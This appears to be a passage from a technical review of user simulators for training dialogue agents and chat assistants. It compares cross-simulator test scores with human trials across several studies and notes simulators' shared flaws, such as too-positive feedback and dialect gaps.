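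Suh and colleagues found that varied persona prompts made a role-playing simulator better for training, but that a single fine-tuned user model was better still. Phan and colleagues' comparison of MIMESIS with GPT-5.5 also favoured the purpose-built simulator, though neither experiment included an ensemble of different simulators. The difficult behaviours that MIMESIS learned give it some of an ensemble's variety. A larger model isn't reliably a better simulator, judging by the two model sizes that Bao and colleagues compared.

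## Does a good cross-simulator score predict success with real people?

A cross-simulator test uses a simulator the agent did not train with as a substitute for real users. Several of the experiments above ended with a small human trial, but two studies allow a more direct check of whether the test predicts success with people. Each study trained agents that differed only in their training simulator, tested every agent with every simulator, and then had people use some or all of the agents.

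### Six restaurant systems

*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* reports on six restaurant-booking systems, each trained with a different simulator. The MUST experiment later used the same six simulators. AgenT, AgenR and AgenG share one agenda and differ only in wording (templates, retrieved sentences and generated text, respectively), while RNNT, RNNR and RNN are neural. Each cell below is a success rate over 200 conversations.

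| Trained with | AgenT | AgenR | AgenG | RNNT | RNNR | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenT | 97.5% | 54.0% | 72.5% | 98.5% | 92.5% | 77.0% |
| AgenR | 96.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 82.0% |
| AgenG | 79.0% | 78.5% | 95.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 81.5% |
| RNNT | 30.5% | 23.0% | 35.5% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 84.0% |
| RNNR | 30.0% | 23.0% | 30.0% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| RNN | 20.0% | 23.5% | 20.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 77.0% |

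Changing only a simulator's wording can greatly lower a system's success rate. The AgenT-trained system succeeds 97.5% of the time with its own simulator but 54.0% with AgenR, which follows the same agenda in different words. The AgenR-trained system succeeds 90.0% of the time with AgenR, so the transfer shortfall is 36 points, and difficulty accounts for only 7.5 points of the drop. When the AgenR-trained system is tested with AgenT, the shortfall is 1.5 points. The AgenT-trained system probably transfers poorly because the policies receive word counts from the user's latest message. AgenT has a vocabulary of 180 words and AgenR has one of 383, so if a policy had learned to react to particular template words, those words would often be missing from AgenR's messages.

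The three systems trained with neural simulators succeed at most 35.5% of the time with the agenda-based ones, while the agenda-trained systems succeed at least 77% of the time with the neural ones. Difficulty doesn't explain this gap, because the RNNT-trained system falls 67 points short with AgenT, while the AgenT-trained system falls only half a point short with RNNT. Transfer works from agenda-based to neural simulators here, but it worked in the opposite direction in the 2018 restaurant experiment, where the agenda-trained policies failed.

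The researchers attributed the problem to the neural simulators not exploring all the paths a conversation can take. After a recommendation, for example, a user may ask whether there is anything else. The agenda-based simulator has a rule for this request. The neural simulators have no such rule and make the request less often, so systems trained with them had less practice in handling it. That would be a lack of practice rather than an exploit of the simulator. The researchers based this explanation on a count of how often each simulator performs each act. They didn't test it directly by adding the request to a neural simulator and retraining a system.

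### What the crowdworkers reported

The researchers then had 100 crowdworkers use each system. Each person received a goal and afterwards reported whether the system had solved the problem. An answer of "partially" counted as half. The matched scores below come from a separate run of 100 conversations per system.

| Trained with | Matched test | Average over six simulators | Solved, according to people |
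|---|---|---|---|
| AgenT | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| AgenR | 92.5% | 93.6% | 90.6% |
| AgenG | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| RNNT | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| RNNR | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| RNN | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

The matched score is 2 to 20 points higher than the human score for all six systems. The AgenR-trained system, which did best with people, ranks first by the average over simulators but fifth by the matched score. In 13 of the 15 pairs of systems, the one with the higher average also did better with people. For the matched score, this holds in 8 pairs, about as many as we would expect by chance.

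The paper doesn't report how these columns correlate, but its figures give a correlation with the human score of 0.86 for the average and 0.77 for the matched score. The matched score's correlation depends heavily on the RNN-trained system, which does worst on all three measures. Without that system, the correlations are 0.80 for the average and −0.54 for the matched score. The average includes the matched test, but leaving that test out still gives 0.84 with all six systems and 0.82 without the RNN-trained one, so the matched test doesn't explain the average's advantage.

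Six systems is a very small sample, however. The 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.16 to 0.98, and the interval around the five-system figure of 0.80 includes zero. Each human score is also uncertain by 5 to 7 points.

Testing with only one simulator could have ranked the systems wrongly. With RNNR as the user, the RNNT-trained system scored 97.5% and the AgenG-trained one 96.5%, but with real people they scored 78.1% and 90.4%. The researchers therefore recommend testing with several types of simulator when a human trial isn't affordable.

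The average is less useful for predicting the human score itself. It is within 3 points of that score for the agenda-trained systems but 15 to 25 points too low for the others. The AgenT-trained system scored 25 points higher than the RNNR-trained one in simulation, but the two did equally well with people.

The human score also depends on the trial. MUST reports the same held-out averages for the agents trained with AgenT, AgenR and RNNT, so it evidently reused these systems. In its trial, the first two succeeded 76% and 84% of the time, a little less than the crowdworkers had reported in the earlier trial. But the RNNT-trained system succeeded only 34% of the time, compared with 78.1% earlier. Half credit for partly solved problems can't explain the difference, because a score of 78.1% means that at least 56% of the crowdworkers gave an unqualified yes. The crowdworkers may have been more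 lenient, or their goals may have been easier. With the agenda-based simulators, this system had scored between 23% and 35.5%, close to its result in the MUST trial but far below its result in the earlier one.

Ten volunteers also read simulated conversations and rated the simulators. They gave RNNT the highest overall rating (4.74) and preferred AgenT (4.50) to AgenR (3.74). Without RNN, simulators with higher ratings tended to produce systems that did worse with people (correlation −0.93). The correlation is based on five systems, so it may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason not to choose a simulator by how well its conversations read. The volunteers found AgenR's retrieved sentences less fluent than templates but more varied, and the variety may have made AgenR better for training.

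### Assistants that differ only in their simulated user

Suh and colleagues ran the other study with language-model assistants for open-ended requests. They used the same starting model (a 3-billion-parameter Qwen), learning algorithm, judges and scoring guide for every assistant. The simulator, but not the assistant, saw a short summary of what a real user had wanted. Conversations lasted at most five exchanges.

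The basic role-playing simulator wrote all the user's messages. A second version took its opening message from WildChat, a large collection of real people's conversations with GPT models, and role-played the rest. A third also drew a persona for each conversation, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth was a user model fine-tuned on about 270,000 WildChat conversations. Suh and colleagues held out a second fine-tuned user model for testing. It was trained on a later, non-overlapping collection of conversations, mostly with newer GPT models.

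These are the judges' average scores out of 100:

| Trained with | Basic role-player | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned | Held-out fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Real openings | 87.6 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Personas | 87.6 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

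When the basic role-player is the test simulator, the assistant trained on it scores 88.5 and the one trained on the fine-tuned user model scores 88.7. All four trained assistants score within about a point of each other on this test, so it barely separates them. When the fine-tuned model is the test simulator, the assistant trained on the role-player scores 72.9 and the one trained on the fine-tuned model scores 82.5.

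The matched scores fall from 88.5 for the assistant trained with the basic role-player to 82.5 for the one trained with the fine-tuned model. A developer who chose by matched score would therefore have picked the assistant that does worst of the four with both fine-tuned models.

### What 283 people preferred

In the human trial, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two unlabelled assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued the conversation from it. The trial included the untrained assistant, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the fine-tuned user model.

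The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people saw no clear benefit from its training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won 58.1% against the untrained one and 57.3% against the one trained with the basic role-player. Both results are statistically significant.

The fine-tuned test simulators therefore gave the highest score to the assistant that people liked best, but their scores were less accurate about the size of the differences. With the fine-tuned model as the user, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people had no preference between them. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model scored another 9.6 points higher, and people noticed that difference.

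The judges may account for some of the 12 points, because the same two models also supplied the training reward. Suh and colleagues used different judges for WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 55.4% of those comparisons with the untrained one, so it still showed a modest improvement under different judges.

WildBench can also be used to check assistants that people never tried. One of these was trained without a simulator, by writing a single next reply to recorded conversations. Across the five trained assistants, including this one, the share of WildBench criteria satisfied has a correlation of only 0.05 with the score from the basic role-player, but 0.98 with the score from the held-out user model. A cross-simulator score can therefore be nearly useless or very informative, depending on which simulator plays the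 user.

The 0.98 probably makes the held-out model look somewhat better than it is. WildBench takes its tasks from the same source of conversations as the fine-tuned user models. It also scores only one reply to a fixed conversation, so an assistant can't get credit for asking a question that helps two turns later. Other language models judge the replies.

The human trial covered only writing, where a difference was most likely to show. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model had its largest lead over the one trained with the basic role-player, 12.9 points, in creative writing, and the two did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. A trial with customer-service or programming tasks might therefore have found a smaller preference or none. The side-by-side format may also have hidden some differences, because each assistant often had to continue a conversation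 that the other had partly written.

### Personas and larger simulators

Suh and colleagues tested improvements to the simulators on WildBench but not with people. When the simulator started with a real opening message, the resulting assistant beat the one trained with the basic role-player 55.2% of the time. Adding personas gave a win rate of 51.0% over the assistant trained with real openings alone, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, so most of the improvement over the basic role-player probably came from the openings. The cross-simulator scores are slightly more favourable to personas, by 2.1 points with each fine-tuned user model. The assistant trained with the original fine-tuned model still beat the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time.

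Using a newer or larger model to role-play users made no clear difference. Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Assistants trained with these won 48.2% and 52.3% of comparisons with the original persona-trained assistant. A more capable model may write more fluently without behaving more like a user.

Larger fine-tuned user models did train better assistants. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter user model beat the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter model 56.8% of the time. The 14-billion model's assistant beat the 7-billion model's only 51.9% of the time, which is within the margin of error, even though going from 7 to 14 billion parameters improved the prediction of real users' words more than going from 14 to 32 billion did. How well a user model predicts text is therefore an uncertain guide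 to how well it trains an assistant.

Each of these comparisons uses only one training run per simulator. The ranking of the four original simulators is better supported, because Suh and colleagues repeated the training with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and got the same ranking on WildBench.

### Other trials with people

An earlier study had a more straightforward success. Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, trained a policy for an in-car music player. They recorded 21 sessions in which hidden human operators acted as the system, and built two simulators from the recordings. One responded to similar system actions with the same mix of user replies. The other was a bigram model adjusted so that no reply had a probability of zero. They trained the policy with the first simulator and tested it with the second.

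The learned policy's average reward was 44.1 in the cross-simulator test and 37.6 with 17 people, a difference of about one standard error. A baseline that imitated the average operator got −1,741 in simulation and −628 with people. The learned policy beat the baseline in both tests, but its lead was almost three times as large in simulation as with people. People also found tasks easier with the learned policy, rating it 5.5 and the baseline 4.8.

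This prediction was fairly easy to get right. The baseline sometimes put hundreds of songs on the screen, and the reward fell steeply with the length of the list, regardless of how the user replied. Almost any simulator would have favoured a policy that showed short lists. Rieser and Lemon also had no learned policy that failed the cross-simulator test, so the study can't show whether a policy that failed would also do poorly with real people.

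In *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, Lemon, Georgila and Henderson tested a policy learned from the recorded travel calls. In simulation, it had earned 37% more reward than the best system in those calls. They adapted it to finding hotels, bars and restaurants, and had 18 people use both it and a handwritten policy. People thought they had completed 81.8% of tasks with the learned policy and 67.6% with the handwritten one, and the learned policy earned 24% more reward. The 37% and 24% gains have different baselines, so together they show only that the learned policy did better than its baseline in both settings. Some of its advantage may not carry over to a larger service, because it could skip questions that the handwritten policy required. Skipping them did little harm in this test because the database held only six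 hotels, six bars and six restaurants.

The GenTUS experiment is the clearest counterexample. Ranking the policies by their success with people gave the reverse of their ranking by average score across simulators. A developer who chose by average score would have picked the policy that people succeeded with least.

### Errors that simulators share

A cross-simulator test can't detect a habit that every simulator rewards, such as the four-slot opening question in 2005. Simulators built on language models also share flaws. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 of them with 451 real users on τ-bench and found that the simulators made the tasks too easy for the agent. Their feedback was uniformly positive, while real users expressed dissatisfaction when warranted. An agent could pass a test with any of these simulators without ever dealing with a dissatisfied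 customer.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, using about 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains. Simulated users tended to leave out the friction people bring to a conversation, which could make test results too optimistic. How closely they resembled people also varied by domain, so a simulator that works for one kind of task may need checking again for another.

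An average can look accurate even when the scores for individual tasks are wrong. *Lost in Simulation* used 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which were based on how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded when GPT-4o also played the customer. This selection fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

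Chance probably explains part of the first discrepancy, because a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second. The agent succeeded 67.8% of the time across all retail tasks, so new simulated runs of the 60% tasks would probably have averaged slightly more than 60%.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). This 11-point gap is larger than the 9-point difference that changing the simulated customer made to the agent's score on the full set of retail tasks. None of the cross-simulator tests above varied the user's dialect, so a high score in them doesn't show that an agent will serve both groups equally well.

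Choosing the most lifelike simulator doesn't reliably solve these problems. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, the simulator that behaved most like the users was not the one that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents. The researchers also instructed simulated users to favour one agent by excusing its errors and praising it more warmly. This bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing methods for evaluating simulators failed to detect it.

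### Reading a failure and a pass

A large transfer shortfall shows that the agent lacks something the new simulator requires, but this matters in practice only if people require it too. The AgenT-trained system struggled with varied wording, which people use, and it solved fewer of their problems than the AgenR-trained one. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, the agenda-trained policies did badly with the neural simulator, but the two that people tried did almost as well as the neural-trained ones. Developers should therefore read the failed conversations and check whether real users do whatever caused the failure.

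Passing a cross-simulator test makes it less likely that the agent depends on quirks of its training simulator that the test simulator doesn't share. A pass is stronger evidence if other agents have failed the same test. Passing with Suh and colleagues' basic role-player tells us little, because every trained assistant scored about 88 with it. With their held-out user model, the assistants' scores differed by almost 10 points.

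Cross-simulator scores are most useful for deciding which agents to try with people. A human trial needs about 200 conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. Testing six agents would take 1,200 conversations, while testing only the two with the best cross-simulator scores would take 400. But this selection can eliminate the best agent. In the GenTUS result, keeping only the top two of the three policies would have eliminated the one that did best with people. A developer can reduce that risk by also keeping any agent whose score is close to the cutoff and the best agent from each type of training simulator.
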